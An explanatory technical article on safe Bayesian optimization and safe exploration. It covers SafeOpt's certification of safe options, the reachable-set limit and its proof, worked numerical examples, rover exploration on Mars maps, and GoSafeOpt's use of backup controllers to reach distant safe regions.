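# Good solutions that safe search cannot reach, and what high confidence costs

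## Searching for better solutions from a known safe start

Safe optimization uses noisy trials to find the best option of an unknown function, under the rule that no trial may fall below a safety threshold. The search starts from a safe seed, one or more options already known to be safe, because the safety of the other options is unknown. It tries the seed options and uses the results to certify similar ones as safe for later trials. Much of the early work concerned medical stimulation and robot tuning, where a single bad trial can hurt a patient or wreck a machine. Under this rule, the search may miss the best safe solution, either because unsafe options separate it from the seed or because the search requires more confidence than the data can support.

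Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, distinguish safe optimization, where every trial must satisfy the constraint, from constrained optimization, where the search may violate it along the way as long as the final answer satisfies it.

### Spinal stimulation and robot tuning

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) posed the problem in this form in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* and gave an algorithm for it, SafeOpt. One of their tests used data from rats with spinal cord injuries. Each option was an electrode placement described by four numbers, and its value was the muscle activity that stimulation triggered in the lower limbs. Bad placements are often painful and set back rehabilitation, so the muscle activity had to stay above a threshold. The data covered 351 stimulations in 126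 distinct configurations.

Three years later, Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) tested a related algorithm on a tetraplegic patient in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. They ran 564 trials over ten weeks, looking for stimulation patterns that improved grip. None of the patterns tried was unsafe, and after about 400 rounds the results were clearly better than those from the physicians' best choice. A fixed list of permitted settings could not have replaced this search, because sensitivity differs from patient to patient. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge (2025) point out in *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* that slightly too much current in the wrong place can start a seizure.

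Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) reported the first use on a real robot in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*. They tuned two gains, the numbers that set how strongly a small drone reacts to its position error and its speed. The search could choose among 10,000 combinations, some of them certain to cause a crash. It began with gains that made the drone fly badly but stably. In each trial, the drone had five seconds to move one metre. After 30 trials it moved quickly and smoothly, and no trial had fallen below the threshold. An ordinary Bayesian optimizer would have started with the combination it knew least about, which makes the drone unstable.

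In the rat data and the first drone experiment, one function measured both reward and safety, so an option counted as safe if it performed well enough. Often, though, an option that performs well is unsafe. A robot's shortest path, for example, may run close to an obstacle (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2021, *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints*). An earlier version of that work (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016, *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*) describes an experiment that used a drone's tracking error as the measure of safety. The search moved towards aggressive settings, which amplified the measurement noise, and the drone crashed. The team then added a separate safety function that capped angular velocity at 0.5 radians per second, and the search stopped short of the dangerous settings.

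In general, the goal is to maximize a reward f(x) while keeping a safety value g(x) at or above a threshold h. In the simplest case, f and g are the same function. The safety margin of an option x is g(x) − h.

### How a trial at one option certifies another

Without assumptions the task is hopeless, because a good result at one option would give no information about the others. The searcher would also not know where to begin, so the methods assume a safe seed. In robotics, the seed often comes from a simulation or an engineer's knowledge, and it may perform poorly. The method in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) still needs a non-empty safe set at the start.

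To move beyond the seed, SafeOpt assumes that the safety value changes by at most L, the Lipschitz constant, per unit of distance between options. If x has safety value g(x), an option at distance d from it has a value of at least g(x) − L·d. If x is 6 above the safety threshold and L is 2, SafeOpt can therefore classify every option within 3 units as safe. If the seed is exactly at the threshold, SafeOpt can classify only the seed itself as safe. For this reason, Berkenkamp and colleagues could not set the drone's threshold equal to the performance of its initial controller, because the search could then not have classified any nearby setting as safe.

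Trials are noisy, so the searcher has to estimate g(x), usually with Gaussian process regression. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of options are jointly Gaussian. A kernel k(x, x′) specifies how strongly the values at two options vary together. With common kernels, this covariance decreases as the options get farther apart, and someone chooses beforehand how fast it decreases. For the drone, the team assumed that changing a gain by 0.05 to 0.1, on a scale 0.7 wide, could greatly alter performance.

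Given past results y, and a prior mean of zero, the prediction for an option x is again Gaussian, with posterior mean μ(x) and posterior standard deviation σ(x):

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(x)

Here K holds the kernel values between all pairs of past trials, k(x) holds those between x and each past trial, s² is the noise variance, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of past results, so an option close to good trials gets a good forecast. The second formula does not include the results y, so with the kernel fixed, uncertainty depends on where the trials were, not on their results. Far from every trial, k(x) is close to zero, so the prediction is close to the prior mean, with nearly the full prior uncertainty.

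The searcher uses these two numbers to form an interval, μ(x) ± β·σ(x), where β is the confidence multiplier. (Some papers, including the original SafeOpt paper, use β for the square of this multiplier.) The lower end is a pessimistic estimate of the value at x, and the upper end is an optimistic one.

The choice of β can decide whether an option counts as safe on the same evidence. In a made-up example, the threshold is 0, the prior standard deviation is 1, and one noise-free trial at the seed gives a result of 2. An option whose value has correlation 0.75 with the seed's then has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.66. With β = 2, the lower end of its interval is about 0.18, so it counts as safe. With β = 3, the lower end is about −0.48, so the search may not try it. In this example, an option needs a correlation of at least 0.71 to count as safe with β = 2, and at least 0.83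 with β = 3.

β depends on how much risk the searcher will accept. In SafeOpt, δ is the allowed failure probability for the whole run. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true function lies inside the interval for every option in every round. A guarantee for each trial separately is much weaker. If every trial had an independent 1% chance of failure, a run of 100 trials would include at least one failure 63% of the time. A crude way to limit the risk for the whole run is to divide δ among the trials, so that δ = 0.1 over 100 trials allows 0.001 for each. The theoretical choice of β avoids that division, but it grows as δ shrinks and depends on B, an assumed upper limit on the complexity of the unknown function.

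In practice, experimenters usually fix β at 2 or 3 instead of using its theoretical value, according to Stenger and colleagues. This often voids the formal guarantee, though the search still behaves cautiously. The drone experiments used 2. As Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge, a constant β roughly limits the chance of failure in each trial, but it does not limit the chance of failure over the whole run.

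### One round of SafeOpt

SafeOpt keeps a certified set of options that the data and assumptions so far show to be safe, and it never tries anything outside that set.

1. The algorithm computes the interval for each option and keeps only the part that overlaps with all earlier intervals. Bounds can therefore tighten but never loosen, and the certified set never shrinks.
2. It certifies neighbours. For each option already in the set, it takes the lower end of the safety interval and subtracts L times the distance to a candidate. If the result is still at or above h, the candidate joins the set.
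3. It lists the certified options that might enlarge the set. An option qualifies if a trial there, coming out as well as the upper end of its interval allows, would certify at least one new option.
4. It lists the certified options that might be the best, meaning those whose optimistic reward is at least as high as the best pessimistic reward in the set.
5. It tries whichever option on the two lists has the widest interval, and adds the result to the data.

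The search can stop once every interval on both lists is narrower than a chosen accuracy ε. It then returns the certified option with the highest pessimistic reward.

On the drone, the first flights used gains very close to the initial ones while the algorithm estimated how far it could safely move from them. It then took coarser steps to expand the region known to be safe, and finally sampled finely around the best settings.

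Later versions change parts of the loop. StageOpt (2018) expands the certified set first and then looks for the best option, which suits problems where comfort and benefit need separate measurements. Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped L from the practical version because a wrong value makes the search either too cautious or unsafe. They instead certified an option whenever the lower end of its own interval cleared the threshold. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) still describes the same basic cycle of certified options, possible expanders and possible maximizers.

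### Where better solutions get lost

A safe region is a connected stretch of truly safe options, and a problem may have several, separated by hazardous gaps. SafeOpt can expand its certified set to the edge of a gap but not across it, no matter how many trials it runs or how good the options on the other side are. Suppose the options form a continuous range, the Lipschitz constant L is 2, and the lower bound at some option is 6 above the threshold. SafeOpt then certifies everything within 3 units as safe. If its assumptions hold, all of those options really are safe, so there can be no gap among them. The seed therefore determines which region the search explores.

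Certification from the Gaussian process alone has no such strict barrier, but Berkenkamp and colleagues note that typical kernels can only classify options near past trials as safe. Sui and colleagues' film-recommendation test illustrates this. SafeOpt had to avoid films that a user would rate below the average of all ratings. Starting from *Return of the Jedi*, it suggested *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all rated above that average. GP-UCB, a standard algorithm with no safety rule, ranged more widely, and its fourth suggestion, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, fell below the average.

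The width of the confidence interval limits the search even within the seed's own region. Suppose trials measure the safety value only to within an error ε. To certify a neighbour at distance d from x, the searcher then needs g(x) − ε − L·d to be at least h. The neighbour's true value is at least g(x) − L·d, so any neighbour that passes exceeds h by at least ε. The search therefore cannot certify safe options with margins smaller than ε. If a strip of these options is the only link between two parts of the region, the search never reaches the second part, even if the options there are well above h. Repeated trials narrow the interval, but a larger β widens it, so on a fixed budget, requiring high confidence limits the search much as poor measurement does.

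This gives two losses. The separation loss is the value of the best safe solution anywhere minus the value of the best one in the seed's safe region. The certification loss is the value of the best solution in that region minus the value of the reachable optimum, which is the best solution that repeated certification from the seed can reach at error ε. If these three solutions are worth 10, 7 and 6, in that order, the separation loss is 3 and the certification loss is 1.

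A search may also return something worth only 5.5. The missing 0.5 is ordinary search error within the reachable set, and better-chosen trials or more of them can remove it. Sui and colleagues observed this kind of error in a simpler alternative to SafeOpt that always tried the certified option with the highest optimistic estimate of reward. On 100 random functions, with 100 different seeds for each, it did worse than SafeOpt on average after 100 trials. It sometimes failed to try poor options at the edge of the certified set that would have led to better ones, and got stuck at a local optimum.

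The same experiment shows how easy it is to overlook the two losses. It measured regret as the shortfall from the reachable optimum, so a safe search that found everything within its reach would have scored zero. GP-UCB, which ignored the threshold and made unsafe trials, scored below zero because it found options better than any that a safe search from the same seed could have certified.

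## The view that safe search can promise only the best reachable solution

Sui and colleagues measured regret from the reachable optimum because they thought no safe algorithm could be expected to find the best option overall. On this view, SafeOpt is not at fault for missing safe solutions that lie beyond an unsafe region. Most later work has kept this standard. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that the reachable set leaves out some safe options, but call it the best one can do without violating the safety constraints. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) also treats the reachable optimum as the natural goal.

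Two proofs support this view. One shows that a searcher who knows only how smooth the safety function is cannot certify any option outside the reachable set as safe. The other shows that SafeOpt comes close to the best option inside that set.

### How far certification can spread

Suppose the searcher has measured the safety value g to within ε at every option in a safe set S. The one-step reachability operator R_ε adds every option that S can then certify:

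R_ε(S) = S ∪ {x : g(x′) − ε − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x′ in S}

An option with margin m therefore lets the searcher certify every option within a distance of (m − ε)/L. The searcher can then measure the new options and apply the operator again. The reachable set, R̄_ε(S₀), is the result of starting from the seed S₀ and repeating this until no new options are added. If the list of options is finite, this takes a finite number of rounds, because every round but the last adds at least one option.

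A smaller ε gives a larger reachable set. The largest possible reachable set is R̄₀(S₀), which the searcher would get from perfect measurements. If no seed option has a margin above ε, the reachable set is just the seed.

Berkenkamp and colleagues extended the operator from Sui and colleagues' single safety function to several. A new option must then pass the test for each function, but the evidence for each can come from a different member of S. For example, one controller setting might show that a nearby setting keeps the robot clear of an obstacle, and another might show that the same nearby setting keeps the motor within its limits.

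### Why nothing outside the reachable set can count as safe

Sui and colleagues state, without spelling out a proof, that an algorithm that learns the function only to within ε can never certify an option outside the reachable set as safe. A short proof constructs a second safety function that fits everything the algorithm has learned but makes every option outside the reachable set unsafe.

Let R be the reachable set. The searcher has tried only options in R and knows g there to within ε. For any option x, let g₂(x) be the largest value of g(x′) − ε − L·d(x, x′) over all x′ in R. On a graph, each option in R has a cone of slope L beneath it, with its tip ε below the true value, and g₂ is the upper surface of all the cones.

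1. g₂ is smooth enough. Each cone changes by at most L per unit of distance, so their upper surface does too.
2. g₂ fits the measurements. At an option x in R, the cone under x itself has the height g(x) − ε. No other cone is higher there, because g(x′) − L·d(x, x′) is at most g(x). So g₂ is exactly ε below g throughout R, which is within the measurement error.
3. g₂ is below the threshold everywhere outside R. If it were at or above h at some x, then some x′ in R would have enough margin to certify x, and x would already belong to R.

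A method that certifies any option outside R on this evidence would make an unsafe trial if g₂ were the true function. The searcher cannot tell which function is true, so a safe method cannot certify any of those options.

The searcher also knows that the seed is safe, and g₂ contradicts this if a seed option has a margin below ε. Adding one more cone at that option, with its tip at h, solves the problem. The new cone stays at or below g everywhere and is below the threshold at every option except the seed.

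This argument doesn't depend on how the algorithm chooses its trials, so a better algorithm would have the same limit. A larger budget would help only up to a point. Even with perfect measurements, when ε is zero and g₂ equals g throughout R̄₀(S₀), every option outside that set could be unsafe.

The proof depends on the searcher knowing nothing about g except its smoothness and the measurements. Further knowledge might rule out g₂, which is an unusual function with a kink wherever two cones meet. For instance, if the searcher knew that g was a straight line, two exact measurements would determine it everywhere. Sui and colleagues came close to this case in their film test. They modelled each user's ratings as a weighted sum of 20 features of the films, so enough ratings of safe films would give a good forecast for all the others, however different.

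Besides smoothness, SafeOpt assumes a norm bound B on the unknown function, which its confidence intervals require. The reachability operator does not use B when it extends safety from one option to another. The impossibility result therefore applies to methods that extend safety through L alone, and a method that used all of SafeOpt's assumptions might certify more options. Sui and colleagues describe such a variant, which also certifies an option when the lower end of its own confidence interval clears the threshold. They call it more aggressive and expect it to do better in some applications.

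Bottero and colleagues defined the reachable set using this kind of certification. Their operator adds an option if it would be classified as safe by every Gaussian process posterior whose intervals contain the true function and extend no more than ε either side of the mean within S. The operator does not use L, so the kernel and the norm bound determine how far the set extends. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, kept the original operator but replaced L·d(x, x′) with the function's norm times a distance computed from the kernel. They point out that Berkenkamp and colleagues' practical version, which drops L, has no guarantee of full exploration.

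These definitions give different reachable sets, so the "best reachable solution" depends on what the searcher assumes. A searcher with stronger knowledge, such as a reliable forecast for distant options, could even reach solutions on the far side of a gap.

### What SafeOpt guarantees

Sui and colleagues' theorem applies to a finite list of options. It assumes that L and B are correct, that the noise is bounded and averages zero, and that the seed is safe. If the algorithm sets its confidence multiplier as the theory requires, the following two statements hold together with probability at least 1 − δ:

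- Every trial has a value at or above the threshold, however long the run lasts.
- After a finite number of trials, the option that SafeOpt would return is worth at least f*_ε − ε, where f*_ε is the value of the reachable optimum.

The number of trials in the second statement grows with the size of R̄₀(S₀) and with 1/ε², and also as δ shrinks.

Both statements hold if the confidence intervals contain the true function in every round, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ. Safety then follows directly, because SafeOpt certifies an option only if the lower end of an interval leaves enough margin.

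To prove the second statement, suppose that repeated trials have made the interval of every possible expander narrower than ε, but that SafeOpt has not yet certified the whole reachable set R̄_ε(S₀). Applying the operator to the certified set would then add some new option x, because some certified option x′ satisfies g(x′) − ε − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h. The upper end of the interval at x′ is at least g(x′), so x′ is a possible expander and its interval is narrower than ε. The lower end is therefore above g(x′) − ε, so SafeOpt can certify x in the next round. Expansion therefore cannot stop before the certified set covers the reachable set.

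The same reasoning applies to the reward. Once the interval at the reachable optimum is narrower than ε, its lower end is above f*_ε − ε. SafeOpt returns the option with the highest lower end, so that option's reward is also above f*_ε − ε. If the reachable optimum is no longer on the list of possible best options, some other option has a lower end above the optimum's upper end and is at least as good.

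Berkenkamp and colleagues proved the same result with separate reward and safety functions. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) extends it to GoOSE, an add-on that makes an existing optimizer safe by controlling which options it may try. After a finite number of extra safety measurements, the optimizer behaves as if it had been given the reachable set from the start, to an accuracy better than ε.

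### An example with two safe regions

In this example, the options x are the numbers from 0 to 10. The safety margin is 2 − |x − 2| for x up to 5, x − 6 between 5 and 8, and 10 − x above 8. The reward is x/8 for x up to 8 and 2 − x/8 above 8. The seed is x = 2, and L is 1, the true rate at which the margin changes.

The margin is at least zero from 0 to 4 and again from 6 to 10, so there are two safe regions with a hazardous gap between them. The best safe option is x = 8, with a reward of 1. It is as safe as the seed, with a margin of 2. The best option in the seed's region is x = 4, with a reward of 0.5, so the separation loss is 0.5.

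The seed has a margin of 2, so with measurement error ε the search certifies every point within a distance of 2 − ε, which is the interval from ε to 4 − ε. At x = 4 − ε the margin equals the error, so the expansion ends there after one round. The reachable optimum is therefore x = 4 − ε, with a value of 0.5 − ε/8 and a certification loss of ε/8. With ε = 0.4, the search can reach x = 3.6, where the value is 0.45.

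In this example, the margin under g₂, the second function from the impossibility proof, is 2 − ε − |x − 2|, because all the cones lie on or below the one under the seed. At x = 8 this is −4 − ε, although the true margin is 2. A safe search from x = 2 cannot make any measurement that distinguishes these two cases.

SafeOpt's theorem guarantees a reward of f*_ε − ε, so in this example ordinary search error may lower the reward by a further ε = 0.4, eight times the certification loss. The guaranteed reward is then only 0.05. Using the same ε for reward and safety suits problems where both have similar scales, but here the reward changes much more slowly than the safety margin.

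If the search had begun at x = 8, it would have had the best option from the start, and both losses would have been zero. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* warns that in mobile networks, too, a search with a poor seed and a cautious setting may never leave the region where it began.

The certification loss is small in this example because the reward rises slowly near the edge. A narrow passage can make this loss much larger. Suppose the margin between the two regions never falls below 0.1, so the gap becomes a barely safe corridor from 3.9 to 6.1. All the options now belong to one safe region, so the separation loss is zero. With ε = 0.2, the search still stops at x = 3.8, where the reward is 0.475 and the certification loss is 0.525. With ε = 0.05, the search can move through the corridor in steps of 0.05 and reach x = 8, so the certification loss is zero.

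Bottero and colleagues tested a function of this type. Between 0 and 2.3, its values stayed close to the safety threshold. The seed was at 0, and the best safe option was beyond 2.3. Their algorithm chose trials by how much they would reveal about the safety of other options, and it eventually learned enough to get past this region. SafeOpt took longer when L was too high or too low. L affected only the choice of trials in this test, because the team used the Gaussian process intervals to certify options as safe.

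### What happens when L is too high

If L is too low, SafeOpt could certify an unsafe option as safe, so a careful searcher will tend to choose a high L. Stenger and colleagues note that finding a valid upper limit is not trivial in practice.

If the options form a continuous range, overstating L slows the search without shrinking the reachable set. In the two-region example with L = 2, each round covers half of the remaining distance to 4 − ε, so the search can get arbitrarily close to that point, although it needs many more rounds. The same is true of any higher L, because the search can always certify some distance around an option whose margin is above ε.

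On a grid, however, neighbouring options are a fixed distance s apart, so an option needs a margin of at least ε + L·s to certify its neighbour. The table shows the results for the same example with s = 0.5 and ε = 0.1.

| Assumed L | Highest option certified | Its reward | Certification loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 3.5 | 0.4375 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.3125 | 0.1875 |
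| 4 | 2.0 (the seed) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With L = 4, certifying a neighbour takes a margin of 2.1, and no option in the region has a margin above 2, so the search never leaves the seed, even with unlimited trials. On a finer grid with a spacing of 0.1, the search reaches x = 3.6 with the same L, compared with 3.9 for the correct L.

Some problems do not allow a finer grid. *Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space* (2026) deals with options that are strings of zeros and ones, so any two differ in at least one digit. The method estimates L from the data, and an estimate that is far too high can stop the safe region from growing beyond the options already tried. The method therefore caps L at the highest safety value among recent safe solutions, so that the neighbours of that solution always count as safe. The cap keeps the search moving, but it is not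 evidence that safety changes that slowly, so the search loses some of its protection where the original estimate would have stopped it.

### When the searcher must also be able to return

An engineer tuning a drone can enter any certified setting before the next flight, but a rover has to drive to each place it examines and may not be able to drive back. Researchers model problems like the rover's as a Markov decision process, in which an agent's action determines, perhaps with some randomness, which state it moves to next. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

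*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defined safety as an agent's ability to return to its starting state. Most exploration methods of the time assumed that an agent could eventually recover from any mistake, but a helicopter cannot recover from a crash. In the paper's definition, someone recalls the agent at a random moment, and a second policy then tries to bring it back. The exploration policy is safe if the agent returns with probability at least δ. A higher δ is therefore stricter, whereas in SafeOpt δ is the allowed chance of failure.

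The agent must be able to choose a single return policy in advance, based on what it believes about its surroundings. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example in which the way back from a particular state leads through one of two places, each with probability one half. The agent knows that a way back exists but not which place it leads through, so entering that state is unsafe.

They proved that deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every case unless P = NP. The proof turns 3SAT, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula, into a map. A passage on the map is open only if the corresponding variable is true, and the agent considers every assignment equally likely. The way home is open in at least one possible world exactly when the formula has a solution.

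Moldovan and Abbeel therefore used a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. It replaces the uncertain map with an average one and subtracts a penalty for each uncertain move. Every policy that passes is safe, but the condition also excludes some safe policies. In one of their small test worlds, moving east would block the agent's return for one of the five possible heights of an unseen square, so the true chance of return was 0.8. The method estimated the chance of failure at 0.4, twice the true value. An agent required to keep at least a 0.7 chance of return would have refused the move, even though it met the requirement.

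Their larger experiment simulated a rover for 15,000 steps on a real map of a part of Mars measuring two kilometres by one. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could enter craters that it could not leave. They measured success by how much exploration reduced the entropy of the height map, which quantifies the rover's uncertainty about the terrain.

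| Required return probability | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

Lowering the return requirement from 0.98 to 0.70 gave the rover 4.7 times as much information. With a requirement of 1, safe exploration was impossible on this map. The rover with no requirement gathered the least information of all, because it soon got stuck in a crater. These figures come from a single landscape, but adding the safety condition also increased the share of squares explored in randomly generated grid worlds.

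*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) added the return condition to SafeOpt's framework. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes that the agent knows where each action leads and is uncertain only about which states are safe. Because of this assumption, SafeMDP needs much less computation than Moldovan and Abbeel's method, which solves a large optimization problem at every step.

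SafeMDP's operator adds a state only if it meets three conditions. A certified state must have enough margin to show that the new state is safe, as in SafeOpt. The agent must also be able to reach the new state from the certified set in one action, and to return to that set through states that pass the safety test. Applying the operator repeatedly from the seed gives a reachable set that is never larger than SafeOpt's and is often smaller. With probability at least 1 − δ, SafeMDP visits no unsafe state and eventually certifies everything in this set for error ε.

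The two-region example shows the extra loss. Suppose x is a position on a hillside, and an agent that goes beyond x = 3 cannot climb back. The options beyond 3, up to 4 − ε, are still safe but no longer meet the return condition. For any ε below 1, the best reachable option falls from 4 − ε to 3, and its reward from 0.5 − ε/8 to 0.375. An agent that ended its search at 4 − ε could go there and stay safely, but SafeMDP rules this out because it requires the agent to be able to continue exploring.

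Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a 120 by 70 metre section of Mars with a crater in one corner and a steep hill in another. The simulated rover could climb slopes of 30 degrees, but they set the safety threshold at 25 degrees as a precaution. SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations and stayed out of the crater. It left some safe ground near the rim uncertified because classifying it with the necessary confidence would have required more data. A version without the return condition quickly reached a state with no safe path to its next target. Another version, which kept the return condition but ignored the safety threshold, crossed the rim and attempted an unsafe action.

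*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) applies the same benchmark to systems with nonlinear dynamics. Its method converges, up to a tolerance ε, to the set of states that are safe, reachable and returnable. Using a known L in addition to the confidence intervals can enlarge the set the method certifies during exploration.

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) presents CoLSAFE-MDP, a successor to SafeMDP that needs no Gaussian process. The algorithm estimates safety at each state as a weighted average of measurements within a fixed distance λ. It requires a known L but no norm bound, and each new measurement takes a constant amount of computing time. Safety may differ by up to L·λ between the state and the places where the measurements were taken, so the confidence interval is always at least 2·L·λ wide,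 however much data is collected. For a given λ, this limits how small an ε the method can guarantee.

CoLSAFE-MDP first explores and then looks for the policy with the highest reward. Murali and colleagues prove that the policy it finds is close to the best, but only among policies that stay within the safe, reachable states. With the settings in their experiments (L = 0.08 and λ = 1), their theorem allows a shortfall of slightly more than 0.16 in reward per step.

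On a Martian map, CoLSAFE-MDP reportedly certified 1,979 states, compared with 674 for SNO-MDP, an earlier method based on Gaussian processes. The 1,979 cannot be a simple count of map squares, because the map was a 40 by 40 grid with only 1,600 squares, about a sixth of them unsafe. The mean reward of the final policy was 0.981 for CoLSAFE-MDP and 0.567 for SNO-MDP. Much of this difference may come from a rule that makes SNO-MDP stop expanding its certified set once its best policy heads back into that set. On a smaller artificial map, where SNO-MDP used the same rule, both methods found similar rewards. CoLSAFE-MDP needed more iterations there but far less computing time. Its advantage is that it covers more of the reachable set with little computing time.

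### What the benchmark leaves out

Supporters of this view concede that there may be better safe options that safe search cannot reach. Bottero and colleagues ran an optimizer with no safety rule on 50 random functions, and it found options better than the reachable optimum, as GP-UCB did in Sui and colleagues' experiment.

*Reachable Global Optimization in AI Systems* (2026) gives the minimum loss from never crossing a barrier as the value of the best solution outside the starting region minus the value of the best one inside it. In the two-region example this is 0.5, the separation loss. A safe searcher cannot calculate this figure because it depends on the value of options that the searcher is not allowed to try.

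Smoothness limits how large the separation loss can be. If the reward can also change by at most 1 per unit of distance, no option in the example can be worth more than about 6.5, which is the reward at x = 4 plus the distance from there to x = 10. The loss can still be as small as zero, as it would be if the reward fell steadily beyond x = 4. If the reward instead rose by 1 per unit from there to x = 8, the loss would be 4. SafeOpt would make the same trials, return the same option and have the same regret in both cases.

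## The view that the far side can be reached without a failure

The impossibility argument assumes that the searcher can learn about an option only by trying it in full, and that it knows nothing about distant options except how fast safety can change. Researchers who think a safe search can get past a hazardous gap drop one of these assumptions. Some watch each trial as it runs and interrupt it before any harm occurs. Others use outside knowledge, such as data from a similar machine, to certify options far from the seed as safe.

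### Interrupting a trial in time

SafeOpt picks a robot's controller settings and receives a reward and a safety value after the trial ends. Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, pointed out that anyone running a robot can also monitor its state, such as its position and speed, during the trial and switch to a safer controller when danger is near. If the switch always comes in time, a trial can safely start with uncertified settings.

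To know when to switch, their algorithm certifies pairs, each made up of a policy (here, a set of controller settings) and a starting state. A pair is safe if the policy keeps the robot safe from that state onwards. The search has three stages:

1. GoSafe runs SafeOpt from the robot's normal starting state.
2. It starts trials from other states as well, to learn which policies can safely take over from where.
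3. It tries policies from outside the certified set. If the robot comes to the border of the states from which a certified policy can take over, GoSafe switches to that policy.

A policy that gets through the third stage without a switch joins the certified set, and SafeOpt then explores around it. A switch does not prove that the policy would have failed, so GoSafe may try the same policy again once it has learned to recover from more states.

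Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to the end of a rotating arm, which falls over unless a controller balances it. GoSafe tuned two of the controller's gains, spending 20 trials on ordinary SafeOpt and 100 on learning where backup policies work before it began the global search. The backup controller had to cut most of the global trials short. Eventually the search found a second safe region, where the best controller earned a slightly higher reward than the best one in the first region. The pole never dropped, but this small improvement took more than six times as many trials as the SafeOpt stage.

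The second stage also needs a grid covering all the states, which is practical only for very simple systems. Ten grid values for each of six state variables would give a million states.

### How GoSafeOpt collects backup policies

*GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for this grid by collecting backup policies from the safe trials it runs anyway. Suppose a robot following policy a passes through state x and completes its trial safely. If another policy later brings the robot to x, switching to policy a will repeat the rest of the safe trial, assuming that the robot's later movement depends only on its current state and the policy in use. Every safe trial therefore provides a backup policy for each state recorded along the way.

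The algorithm alternates between local and global exploration.

1. In local exploration it runs SafeOpt within the certified set. It stores each state visited, together with the policy that was running.
2. When the certified set has stopped growing and the remaining uncertainty is below ε, it begins global exploration. It picks the policy outside the certified set about whose safety it is most uncertain, and starts a trial.
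3. At each measurement of the state, it checks a boundary condition, which decides whether the trial may continue. If the condition fails, the algorithm switches to a backup policy and puts the interrupted policy on a list of failed attempts.
4. If the trial ends without a switch, the new policy joins the certified set. Local exploration starts again from there and may uncover a whole new safe region.

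After each round of local exploration, the algorithm has more backup policies, so it rechecks the list of failed attempts and removes any policy that the boundary condition would no longer interrupt at the same state. The search ends when every policy is either in the certified set or on that list.

The boundary condition lets a trial continue from state x if the algorithm has stored some policy a′ and state x′ for which

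l(a′) ≥ Lₓ · (‖x − x′‖ + Ξ)

Here l(a′) is the pessimistic estimate of the safety margin of a′, and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two states. Lₓ is the most that safety can change per unit of distance between states, and Ξ is the farthest the robot can move between two measurements. If there are several safety functions, the same stored pair must pass the test for each.

Suppose a stored policy has a pessimistic margin of 3, Lₓ is 2 and Ξ is 0.5. The trial may then continue while the robot is within a distance of 1 from the stored state. If the robot is 0.9 away at one measurement, it can be at most 1.4 away at the next. That is beyond the limit, so the algorithm switches to the backup policy, which still has a margin of at least 3 − 2 × 1.4 = 0.2. The term Ξ makes the algorithm switch one measurement before it would be too late. More frequent measurements reduce Ξ and let trials go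 further. If Ξ were 0.25, the robot could move 1.25 away before a switch.

### What GoSafeOpt assumes and guarantees

Like SafeOpt, GoSafeOpt needs a safe seed, a norm bound and known limits on how fast safety can change. It also relies on three assumptions about the trial.

- **Frequent measurement.** The algorithm measures the state at short, regular intervals. If the measurements are noisy, it has to add an allowance to Ξ, and the safety guarantee becomes slightly weaker.
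- **Bounded movement.** The robot never moves farther than Ξ between measurements, and the searcher knows Ξ. Sukhija and colleagues admit that this number can be hard to estimate. They suggest a cautious value from a simulator or from controlled experiments with the seed policy.
- **Safety as a minimum along the path.** The safety value of a trial is the lowest value at any moment, such as the robot's smallest distance from an obstacle.

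The third assumption excludes harm that adds up. Suppose a motor can take 10 units of heat in one trial. An uncertified policy produces 6 units before the switch, and the backup policy produces another 6 afterwards. Each amount is acceptable alone, but together they damage the motor.

Under these assumptions, all trials in the run are safe with probability at least 1 − δ, including those that start with uncertified policies. This does not contradict the impossibility argument, because GoSafeOpt tests whether a distant policy is safe by running it for as long as a retreat is possible, instead of certifying it in advance.

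The optimality theorem guarantees that GoSafeOpt eventually returns a policy within ε of the best safe one, but only if the best one becomes discoverable at some point in the search. A policy is discoverable if repeated certification can reach it from policies already in the certified set. Unlike SafeOpt, GoSafeOpt can make the best policy discoverable during the search by finding a first safe policy in the same region.

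In the earlier example with two safe regions and ε = 0.4, the best option was x = 8. If a global trial succeeds at x = 7, where the margin is 1, local exploration can certify everything up to 7.6 and then go on to 8, which eliminates the separation loss of 0.5. A success at x = 6.3, where the margin is only 0.3, would not allow further expansion, although the reward there, 0.79, is higher than anything in the first region.

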